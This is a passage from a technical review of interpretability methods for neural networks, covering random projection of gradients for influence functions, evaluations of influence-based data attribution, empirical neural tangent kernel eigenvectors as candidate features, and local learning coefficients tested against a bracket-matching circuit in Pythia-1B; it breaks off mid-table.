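Storing full gradients for a large training set is impractical, so many methods reduce each p-dimensional gradient to s numbers by multiplying it by Ωᵀ, where Ω is a random p × s matrix. The usual justification is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For any n vectors and any ε between 0 and 1, a random projection to s dimensions keeps every pairwise distance within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability, if s is at least a constant times ln(n)/ε², regardless of p. For a million gradients, whatever their dimension, about 3,700 projected dimensions keep all squared distances within 20% with 99% probability.

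However, influence depends on the inverse of C, and the lemma does not cover inverses. With a million perpendicular gradients of length one, every nonzero eigenvalue of C is one millionth. Inverting C on their span gives each gradient an influence of 1,000,000 on itself and zero on the others. Projection to 3,700 dimensions leaves the distances nearly unchanged, but a million vectors can no longer all be perpendicular. They spread about evenly across the 3,700 dimensions, so the projected covariance has eigenvalues near 1/3,700. Each gradient's influence on itself falls to about 3,700, and its influence on each of the others is typically around 60 in magnitude instead of zero.

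*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Without a ridge, projection preserves influence if and only if it keeps distinct vectors in the range of A distinct, which requires s to be at least the rank of A. With a smaller s, no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients. Since the rank is often close to the number of examples, s would have to grow with the dataset.

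### The effective dimension

A ridge changes the requirement. The number that matters is then the effective dimension,

d(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ),

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. A direction with an eigenvalue far above the ridge counts as nearly one, and a direction far below it as nearly zero. Hu and colleagues prove that a sketch of order d(λ)/ε² is enough, and that some matrices need one that large if the projection is Gaussian. Projection still distorts the small eigenvalues, but the ridge dominates them both before and after, so the inverse hardly changes.

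Suppose a billion eigenvalues follow 1/i, which is close to the tail that Meterez and colleagues measured for the Gauss-Newton matrix. Each term of the sum becomes 1/(1 + λi), and the total is about (1/λ) ln(1 + 10⁹λ).

| Ridge λ | Eigenvalues above the ridge | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 13,800 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 115,000 |

For λ = 0.001, the rank is a billion but the effective dimension is about 13,800. The 1,000 directions above the ridge contribute just 693. The rest comes from the very many directions below the ridge, each of which contributes little. The number of eigenvalues above the ridge is therefore a poor guide to sketch size when the spectrum decays slowly.

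In experiments on three small image models, Hu and colleagues needed sketch dimensions 10 to 100 times the effective dimension. In this example, that would mean at least 138,000 numbers per gradient and a 76-gigabyte matrix to invert.

One gap in the guarantee is that it bounds the error relative to the influence without a ridge, which is very large in flat directions. For a gradient along the millionth eigenvector in the example, an ε of 0.1 allows an error of 100,000, although the true influence with the ridge is about 1,000. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for gradients in the flattest directions, where Merullo and colleagues found memorized passages using their curvature edit.

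The other gap arises when a new query's gradient lies partly outside the span of the training gradients. The part outside the span does not affect the result of the exact formula, but projection mixes it with the rest. The bound on this leakage again requires a sketch as large as the rank, although the leakage shrank quickly in the experiments.

A larger ridge makes projection more accurate, but it also discards curvature information. When λ is very large, A + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity, and influence reduces to the inner product of two gradients. Hu and colleagues found that influence usually predicted the results of retraining best at an intermediate ridge. They suggest using a large sketch to choose the ridge on validation data, then deciding how small the sketch can be.

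### How TRAK, LoGra and GraSS compress gradients

*GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) compares the main compression methods. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient with 16.8 million entries, which these methods can compress to 4,096 numbers.

- **TRAK** projects the whole gradient. A dense random matrix for this layer would take 275 gigabytes, so TRAK's software uses a structured transform that never stores one.
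- **LoGra** projects the input activations and the output gradients separately, to 64 numbers each, and then multiplies them together. Its two random matrices take about two megabytes.
- **GraSS** keeps a subset of the gradient's entries, chosen at random or by a learned mask, and adds each one, with a random sign, to one of the output slots. A version for linear layers, FactGraSS, first keeps 128 activations and 128 output gradients, so it never forms the full gradient.

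LoGra's savings come with a weaker theoretical guarantee. For a projection built from two factors, the sketch size needed to guarantee error ε grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving the guaranteed error takes sixteen times as many dimensions rather than four times as many.

On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, FactGraSS compressed gradients about 2.7 times as fast as LoGra did. But the whole process of computing and saving them sped up by only about 17%, because computing the gradients takes most of the time.

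Researchers often judge such methods by the linear datamodeling score. They train many models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output on a query by adding up the influences of the examples it was trained on, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores for GPT-2 small. Its method stores each projected gradient as a product of thin matrices, which takes less storage and so allows larger projections.

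| Method | Curvature | Score | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inner product | none | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGra | from C, projected | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF | from C, projected | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | from F, unprojected | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

The first two rows use gradients projected to the same size, so most of the fivefold difference should come from curvature. EK-FAC scored highest but had to recompute the training gradients.

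Li and colleagues also measured how concentrated the projected gradient covariance is, using 100,000 examples per model. The top 10% of directions held 36–49% of the total in GPT-2 small and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and 53–77% in the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. These figures are for projected matrices with 576 to 5,376 dimensions per layer type. Projection distorts a spectrum in the same way as a small sample, because a Gaussian projection to s dimensions gives the eigenvalues of a covariance estimated from s random vectors. The remaining eigenvalues therefore include contributions from the long tail of the full spectrum.

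Some directions are also better to keep than random ones. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, multiply each gradient by (A + λI)^(−1/2), so that influence becomes an ordinary inner product. They prove that the leading principal components of these rescaled gradients minimize a worst-case error over possible queries. If C equalled F, the variances of the components would add up to the effective dimension. In practice, they approximate the components with EK-FAC and store only the sign of each coordinate, plus a scale for each layer. On GPT-2, this method predicted the results of retraining better than rival compressions that used sixteen times the storage. The tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, not the accuracy of those scores.

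### From reading the top results to controlled tests

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to estimate influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. This showed that the calculation was possible at that scale, but they drew their conclusions about what the large models had learned mostly from reading the highest-ranked passages. Later studies tested retrieval more systematically, with mixed results. *Under the Influence* reports that EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters placed documents supporting a fact in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Another method, TrackStar, which uses projected gradients and their covariance, did worse than keyword search at finding passages that state a fact.

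*Under the Influence*, the controlled evaluation of November 2026, asks whether high-ranked examples have the property that the model learned from them. Its design has three steps:

1. Remove every sentence with a given property from the training data, such as reflexive pronouns or mentions of a fact's two entities.
2. Train one GPT-2-style model on all the data and another on the filtered data. Keep only the test questions that the first gets right and the second gets wrong.
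3. For each question, rank the training sentences by how much more they influence the correct answer than an incorrect one, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The largest models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Filtering lowered accuracy on reflexives from 75% to 50%, so the removed sentences mattered. It lowered accuracy on facts by less than four points, which left only 52 usable facts in one corpus and 261 in the other.

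| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts | 35% in one corpus, 26% in Wikipedia |

Keyword search found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but it did worse in the other cases. Many sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities.

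K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest overall. The eigenvalue correction removed most of the error in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, but in a smaller comparison here it raised average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

Projection had a larger effect on the rankings. Scores from projected gradients had a rank correlation of 0.20–0.75 with scores from the unprojected method of 2023, yet precision differed by at most six points. Two methods can therefore find relevant sentences about equally often but rank them differently. The comparison used 16 queries per property, and the unprojected method also compressed the query gradients, so projection may not account for the whole difference in rankings. The study used one training run per dataset, so it did not measure how much the rankings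 vary between runs.

### Retraining without the influential examples

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested influence by removing data and retraining. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain it directly, ranked the rest with EK-FAC, and removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus.

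Removing the evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on held-out test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test questions also lowered accuracy less than removing the evidence did. The effect was specific to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed, with accuracy falling by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 on others.

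This is good evidence that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter. But the experiment had no control group of sentences ranked by gradients without curvature, so it doesn't show how much the curvature contributed.

Predicting the effect of removing a single example is harder. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times on 1,024 text sequences, leaving out one of 50 sequences in most of the runs and averaging over 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. With the full dataset, removing the top-ranked 1% of examples for a query raised the query's perplexity by about 2.9, while removing the bottom-ranked 1% lowered it by 0.7. Both removals shortened training equally, so the difference must come from which examples were removed. However, Li and colleagues used only ten queries.

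Repeatedly retraining the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the query's text became more likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) supports this substitute by checking it against full retraining, but training a finished model further on some examples does not establish what it originally learned from them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

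One reason for weak results may be the loss rather than the curvature. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so it was known which documents had taught the model each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK retrieved fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

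The cause resembles the problem with memorized text in the first table. The cross-entropy gradient of a token with probability p has a factor of 1 − p, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by replacing the loss with −log[p/(1 − p)], and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact plus misleading documents, these changes raised the share retrieved by a plain gradient inner product, which uses no curvature, from 1% to 100%. On a separate benchmark that involved retraining models, changing the loss alone improved results for TRAK, EK-FAC and the inner product by up to 4.9 times.

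This is compatible with curvature improving the GPT-2 scores, because finding the documents that taught a new fact is a different task from predicting how a random subset of ordinary text changes the loss. But it means that a failed attribution is weak evidence of a poor curvature estimate unless the researchers have also varied the loss.

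## Features from the empirical neural tangent kernel

Influence functions compare loss gradients, which require labels and nearly vanish on text the model already predicts well. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) avoids both problems by comparing the gradients of the model's outputs. For a single output, each eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to each input. Lin conjectures that the leading eigenvectors track features the model has learned.

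### Why an eigenvector is a candidate feature

A feature here is a function that takes high values on inputs with some property, such as text whose next word is a verb, and low values on the rest. An eigenvector u of the kernel K is such a function on the inputs xᵢ used to compute K. It extends to any new input x, whose score is Σᵢ uᵢK(xᵢ, x).

One reason to look at the leading eigenvectors is that gradient descent with a small learning rate reduces error fastest along them. Suppose a network has one output and a squared-error loss, and e is the vector of its residuals. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηJᵀe, which changes the outputs by about −ηJJᵀe = −ηKe. Each step therefore multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01, the error halves at every step if the eigenvalue is 50, but takes 69 steps to halve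 if the eigenvalue is 1.

In the theory of infinitely wide networks, K stays constant during training, so the network fits the patterns in the leading eigenvectors of K first. In a language model, the parameters move far enough to change K, and the formula then holds for only one small step at a time. The theory does not connect the eigenvectors of K at the end of training with the features the model uses, so the conjecture depends on experiments.

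### Computing the leading eigenvectors

Storing the Jacobian would take 40,000 gigabytes in Lin's example of 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters. The Lanczos algorithm needs only the products J(Jᵀv), where v takes 0.4 megabytes and Jᵀv takes 0.4 gigabytes. Lin runs it for 2k steps to approximate the top k eigenvectors.

For N inputs with C outputs each, the kernel can take two matrix forms. The **per-class kernel** uses one output and is N × N, while the **flattened kernel** uses all C outputs and is NC × NC. Either kernel can be layerwise, meaning it includes only the gradients with respect to one layer's parameters.

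The flattened kernel is awkward for language models because C is the size of the vocabulary. Google's Gemma-3-270M has 262,144 tokens, so with 1,024 inputs each Lanczos vector would take about a gigabyte. But the model computes its scores as f = Ur, where r is the final hidden layer, with 640 entries, and U is the unembedding matrix. For any parameter outside U, the gradient of f is U times the gradient of r. The output kernel is therefore

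K_out = (I ⊗ U) K_r (I ⊗ Uᵀ),

where K_r is the kernel of the final hidden layer and I ⊗ U applies U to each input separately. Let S = I ⊗ UᵀU. The much smaller matrix S^(1/2)K_rS^(1/2) has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K_out, and multiplying its eigenvectors by (I ⊗ U)S^(−1/2) gives those of K_out. This is exact, and it reduces each Lanczos vector to 2.6 megabytes.

### Modular addition

Lin first tested the conjecture on a small MLP that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Researchers already know the algorithm this network learns. The hidden units compute waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), and the output layer combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. Each of a, b, a + b and a − b has 28 waves, a cosine and a sine for each of 14 frequencies k.

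The kernel's eigenvalues drop sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th. Lin compares a group of eigenvectors with a set of waves by summing the squared inner products between them, which gives at most 28.

| Eigenvectors | Waves | Overlap, out of 28 | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 56 | in a | 27.54 | 1.83 |
| 57 to 112 | in a + b | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The overlap of 26.53 is the better evidence of learning, because the top 56 eigenvectors already matched their waves before training. The network receives each number as a list of 29 entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The first layer's kernel contains the inner product of two such inputs, which counts how many of their numbers agree. That count stays the same if a shifts by the same amount in both inputs, and kernels with this symmetry have waves as eigenvectors. The match before training therefore comes from how the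 data are encoded and would appear whatever the network's task.

The waves in a + b overlapped little with the kernel at the start. Their overlap rose fastest at the onset of grokking, when the network suddenly began to answer new problems correctly, some time after fitting its training examples.

The other test on modular addition used a one-layer transformer, which relies on only a few frequencies that vary with the random seed. In the main run there were two, giving four waves in a + b. The top five eigenvectors of the unembedding layer's kernel overlapped with these by 3.97 out of 4. Four more runs gave weaker results:

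| Accuracy on new problems | Frequencies used | Overlap with waves in a + b |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.94 out of 4 |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.41 out of 8 |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.26 out of 6 |
| 67.0% | 4 | 4.36 out of 8 |

The overlap falls from 98.5% to 54.5% of its maximum as accuracy falls. One would expect this if the eigenvectors track an algorithm that some runs have only partly learned, but there are only four runs, and the number of frequencies also varies.

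However, the unembedding result can be obtained from the final hidden activations alone. Since f = Ur, the gradient of a score with respect to its own row of U is r, so the per-class kernel for U is the matrix of inner products between these activations. Its eigenvectors are those of an uncentred principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Lin's formulas show that the kernel for the MLP's output weights also reduces to inner products between hidden activations in this model. The transformer experiment therefore shows that principal components recover the waves at these layers, but it does not show that gradients add anything.

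### Grammar features in Gemma-3-270M

The Gemma experiment included PCA as a baseline. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 128 for each of eight parts of speech. In each passage, the actual next word and the model's predicted next word both had that part of speech. Software also labelled the predicted words for six other properties, such as past tense.

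For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for the MLP's output weights. The baseline was the top 25 principal components of the residual stream (the activations passed from layer to layer) at each layer, so each method had 450 candidate directions. For each grammatical feature, Lin used half the passages to choose the best direction and tested it on the other half. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so chance is 0.5.

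| Feature of the predicted word | Best eNTK direction | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |

The eNTK did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, with a mean gain of 0.034. Lin repeated the experiment on three new samples of passages, and the eNTK did better on 14 of 14 features, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13. The mean gain ranged from about 0.025 to 0.036 across the four samples. A single score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, because only about 64 test passages have any given part of speech. One feature's result is therefore weak evidence, but 49 wins in 55 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

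The advantage is small, and its source is unclear. The kernel at each layer combines inner products of the MLP's hidden activations with a gradient factor that reflects how later layers use them, whereas the baseline used the residual stream. A PCA of those hidden activations would be a better baseline, because any remaining advantage would have to come from the gradients.

It would also help to compare both methods with a baseline that uses only the last word of each passage. Lin lists the 20 passages that score highest on an eigenvector associated with infinitives, and 15 of them end in "to", so this baseline would probably do well on that feature too.

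Absolute scores might be lower on ordinary text. The sample has equal numbers of passages for each part of speech, which makes grammar a main source of variation and favours both methods. Both also used labels to choose among the 450 directions. Without labels, a researcher would have to recognize a feature from its top passages. This seems possible for some directions, since a common noun followed 19 of the top 20 passages for one eigenvector and a proper noun followed the other passage.

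Lin argues that the method has an advantage because it needs little data, whereas 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding features in activations. But an autoencoder trained on other text could be run on these passages, and would be a stronger baseline than PCA.

### Kernels as stand-ins for the network

Earlier work used the eNTK to imitate a trained network rather than to find features in it. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fitted surrogate models that predict a class from a weighted sum of an input's kernel similarities to the training examples. Its main kernel sums the gradient inner products across classes and rescales the total to a cosine similarity. The rank correlation between the surrogate's confidence and the network's was between 0.70 and 0.88 across image classifiers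 and a BERT model that classifies sentences as grammatical or not.

Computing the tangent kernel for BERT took 1,200 hours. Projecting each gradient to 10,240 random dimensions reduced this to 22 minutes and lowered the correlation only from 0.81 to 0.80. A kernel built from the activations of several layers, without gradients, reached only 0.65 on BERT, but on a ResNet-18 image classifier it reached 0.77, almost the same as the tangent kernel's 0.78.

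Engel and colleagues also tested whether the kernel could detect poisoned data. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and relabeled those images as one target class. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. The tangent kernel caught every poisoned test image with 99.99% precision. The activation kernel also caught them all, with 99.71% precision, so gradients added little here either.

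Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, compress the inputs as well as the gradients, in three steps:

1. Replace the training images with a much smaller set of synthetic ones, which reduces the number of Jacobian calculations by a factor of 20 to 100.
2. Project the gradients onto random directions.
3. Combine the projected gradients into a few weighted sums that cover the kernel's main eigenvectors, both within clusters of similar images and between clusters.

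Together, these steps reduce computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000. The tests used ResNet-18 on two sets of photographs, ImageNette and ImageWoof. On ImageNette, 31 to 41 eigenvectors accounted for 95% of the trace of each class's kernel, computed on 500 synthetic images. A surrogate built from five combined gradients classified 76% of the test images correctly and agreed with the network on 78%.

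These results show that a small part of the kernel is enough to reproduce most predictions. Mahowald and colleagues did not test whether the kernel's eigenvectors correspond to interpretable features. Extending the method to language models would require a new first step, because the existing one adjusts pixels gradually and matches stored batch-normalization statistics. Text is discrete, and language models generally have no such statistics.

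### Shortcuts and the choice of inputs

A leading eigenvector may represent a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove a version of this for linear networks on clustered data. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is the cluster's share of the data times the squared length of its mean, plus the average variance within clusters.

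Suppose the means have length one, the variance within clusters is 0.1, and two clusters contain 95% and 5% of the examples. Their eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the large cluster's direction seven times as fast as the small cluster's. According to the same paper's formula for the trained network, the two directions have final weights of 0.90 and 0.33. Without the variance within clusters, both weights would be 1.

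Lim and colleagues then measured alignment with the eNTK in a pretrained ResNet-18. In one dataset, Waterbirds, 95% of the water birds appear against water. Labels based on shortcuts aligned more closely with the leading eigenvectors than the true labels did. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions.

Finding a shortcut is useful if the network relies on it, but a feature's eigenvalue depends on the sample as well as the network. If a feature adds the same amount to the kernel for every pair of inputs that share it, its eigenvalue is proportional to the number of inputs that have it. A feature present in 128 of Lin's 1,024 passages would have an eigenvalue about 13 times that of an equally strong feature present in ten. A rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore be missing from the top 25 eigenvectors only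 because the sample contains few examples of it.

The choice of outputs matters too. Lin's Gemma kernel covers only the token immediately after each passage, so it could miss a property that affects only later text.

The kernel also depends on how the parameters express the function. In the two-parameter model f = abx, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, which is 5xx′ for a = 2 and b = 1. Setting a = 4 and b = ½ leaves the function unchanged but increases the kernel to 16.25xx′. In a deeper network, such rescaling changes how much each layer contributes to the kernel, which can change its eigenvectors.

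### Close eigenvalues and the tail

Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix, so Lin compares whole groups of them in the modular addition experiments. The spectra in those experiments drop sharply, which makes the groups easy to identify, but the spectra of larger networks may not. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) reports heavy-tailed kernel spectra in three image classifiers. If the eigenvalues followed the earlier λ₁/i example, the gap between the 25th and 26th would be only λ₁/650.

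The Gemma experiment scores eigenvectors one at a time. If two grammatical features were mixed across two eigenvectors, neither eigenvector would score well on either feature, even though the pair would contain both. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the kernel lacks a feature. Fitting a classifier to groups of neighbouring eigenvectors could test for such mixing, with the same number of principal components as a control.

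Restricting the analysis to the leading eigenvectors may also miss much of what training adds late. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, measure where in the spectrum a model is still learning. Their "spectral position" is the average eigenvalue, as a fraction of the trace, weighted by how much of the loss's gradient with respect to the outputs lies along each eigenvector. It can be computed without the kernel, as

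‖∇_θL‖² / (tr(K) · ‖∇_fL‖²).

In the two-parameter model, with residuals of 2 and 0, this is 20/(50 × 4) = 0.1. The kernel has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and a tenth of the squared residual lies along its eigenvector.

Nikolaou and colleagues tracked this quantity in Llama 2 models of several sizes while training them on simple stories. It fell by orders of magnitude during training and reached lower values in larger models. They interpret this as a model fitting coarse patterns first and then refining its predictions along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The leading eigenvectors could still describe things the model learned early, since a pattern drops out of the loss gradient once the model has fitted it. But the finer distinctions that separate large models from small ones may lie in the tail of the spectrum, where individual eigenvectors are hardest to compute. The paper leaves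 open whether eigenvectors correspond to levels of meaning at all.

### Testing whether the model uses a feature

Lin describes the results as correlational, because no experiment changed the model along an eigenvector and measured the effect on its behaviour. The obvious intervention would not show whether the results are causal. For a single output, the eigenvector u corresponds to the parameter direction Jᵀu, and a small step ε along it changes the outputs by about εJJᵀu = ελu. The outputs therefore change most on the inputs with the largest entries in u, however the network works. Likewise, the output on a new input changes by about ε times the score defined at the start of this section.

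Removing a direction would be more informative. For example, one could project out the hidden activations associated with the infinitive eigenvector and measure whether the model gets worse at predicting infinitives while its other predictions stay the same. Comparing this with the effect of removing a principal component of similar size would show whether the eigenvector is a better guide to what the model uses.

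The largest model in Lin's experiments has 270 million parameters, but the method should scale more easily than Hessian calculations, whose Lanczos vectors have one entry per parameter. For a seven-billion-parameter model with a hidden width of 4,096, the 50 Lanczos vectors for one layer's kernel would take 0.8 gigabytes, compared with 1.4 terabytes for 50 Hessian vectors. On the same 1,024 passages, the kernel-vector products would require roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per layer, or a little over three minutes at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

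## Local learning coefficients tested against a known circuit

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compares another summary of the loss, the local learning coefficient (LLC), with a known circuit. Ji, Wang and Sun found the circuit in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, using interventions alone. They then checked whether the geometry of the loss singles out the same components and changes at the same points in training. Lin did not test the kernel eigenvectors by intervening on the model, and the K-FAC edits of OLMo-2 changed its behaviour, but there was no known circuit to compare them with.

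### Measuring a model by volume

Let K be the rise in loss when the parameters move away from their trained values. Near the trained model, some set of parameter settings keeps K below a small number ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Eigenvalues are μᵢ from here on.)

If K(u, v) = (u + v)², the settings with K below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0, with a width proportional to ε^½. Inside a fixed neighbourhood, the strip's length hardly changes as ε shrinks, so its area is also proportional to ε^½ and λ is ½. The model has two parameters, but the data determine only their sum. If K were u² + v², the settings would form a disc of area πε, and λ would be 1.

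In simple cases like these, each direction with ordinary curvature adds ½ to the LLC. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and an unused direction adds nothing. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) also describes λ as the number of extra bits of parameter precision needed to halve the permitted error ε.

The LLC can detect structure that the Hessian misses. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model outputs a + b − ab and has trained values a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0, so each backs up the other. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v². Every second derivative is zero at the trained point, so the Hessian is the same as it would be if neither parameter mattered, but the LLC is ½.

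### Estimating the LLC from noisy draws

The standard estimator draws random parameter changes u with probability proportional to

exp(−τK(u) − ‖u‖²/2r²),

and averages τK(u) over the draws. The inverse temperature τ penalizes higher loss, and the radius r keeps the draws near the trained model. (Many papers write nβ for τ and γ for 1/r².) If the volume law holds where the draws fall, K follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/τ, so the average of τK is λ.

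Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws by adding noise to gradient descent. Starting from the trained weights, it repeats the update

u ← u − (η/2)(τ∇K + u/r²) + √η ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise in every weight. The gradient usually comes from a small batch of examples.

For a quadratic loss, K = ½Σμᵢuᵢ², the average has an exact formula. Each uᵢ is then an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(τμᵢ + 1/r²), which equals r²/(1 + τr²μᵢ). Multiplying by ½τμᵢ and adding up the directions gives

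q = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ/(1 + τr²μᵢ).

This is half the effective dimension from the theory of influence functions, with a ridge of 1/(τr²). q is about ½τr² times the trace when τr² is small, and about half the number of eigenvalues above the ridge when it is large. For τr² = 1,000, eigenvalues of 1, 0.001 and 0.000001 contribute 0.4995, 0.25 and 0.0005 to q.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) can estimate q without drawing any parameter settings.

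### The loss kernel and susceptibilities

The **loss kernel** of Adam and colleagues is the covariance of two examples' losses over draws of this kind. If the loss is quadratic and the examples have gradients g and g′, the covariance is approximately gᵀ(τH + I/r²)⁻¹g′. Up to a constant factor, this is the influence formula with a ridge. They applied the kernel to the small arithmetic transformer described earlier and to Inception-v1, an image classifier with about seven million parameters. On 10,000 photographs, it separated animals from objects and grouped dogs, primates, birds and insects within the animals. They caution that the kernel depends on how strongly the draws are localized, and that it measures correlation, not causation.

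A **susceptibility** estimates how part of a model would respond to a change in the training data. Let φ be the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. If the data contained slightly more of an example with loss ℓ, the average of φ would change at a rate proportional to −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where L is the average loss. A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps to predict that example, and a positive one suggests that it works against the prediction. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used susceptibilities to track the formation of the induction circuit in a three-million-parameter transformer, and found a previously unknown structure for counting spaces. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M. Half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders, and the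 clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest application so far is to a reward model with nine billion parameters.

### A circuit for matching brackets

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, or 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints. Ji and colleagues gave the model strings of nested brackets of four types, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. An algorithm can solve this task with a stack, a list in which items are added and removed at one end, so each intermediate quantity has a known value to look for.

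The final model ranks the correct closing bracket first at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero and measured how much worse the model performed. They also restored components to a disabled model until it recovered 80% of its preference for correct brackets. They then used attention patterns and further interventions to assign roles to 26 components in five stages. These components encode the tokens, update the stack, read off the required bracket type, map it to a closing bracket and shape the final prediction.

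On new strings, removing a 24-dimensional subspace that represents the stack lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. These results are strong evidence for the circuit and don't depend on curvature.

To measure the geometry, they varied one component's weights at a time. They defined K as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities are from those of the original checkpoint. Each checkpoint is therefore an exact minimum of K, and the Hessian of K there is the component's Fisher matrix.

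They also defined a region in which a change counts as local. Within it, the KL divergence is at most 0.02, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, cross-entropy changes by at most 0.1, and no weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half its typical size.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each, with two chains per case. Each reference run had 160 updates.

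| Setting | Median final displacement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending inside the region | Mean bracket loss of the final full model (1.38 originally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference software settings, τ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a step size ten times larger | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Settings of their sweep over all checkpoints | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localization | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

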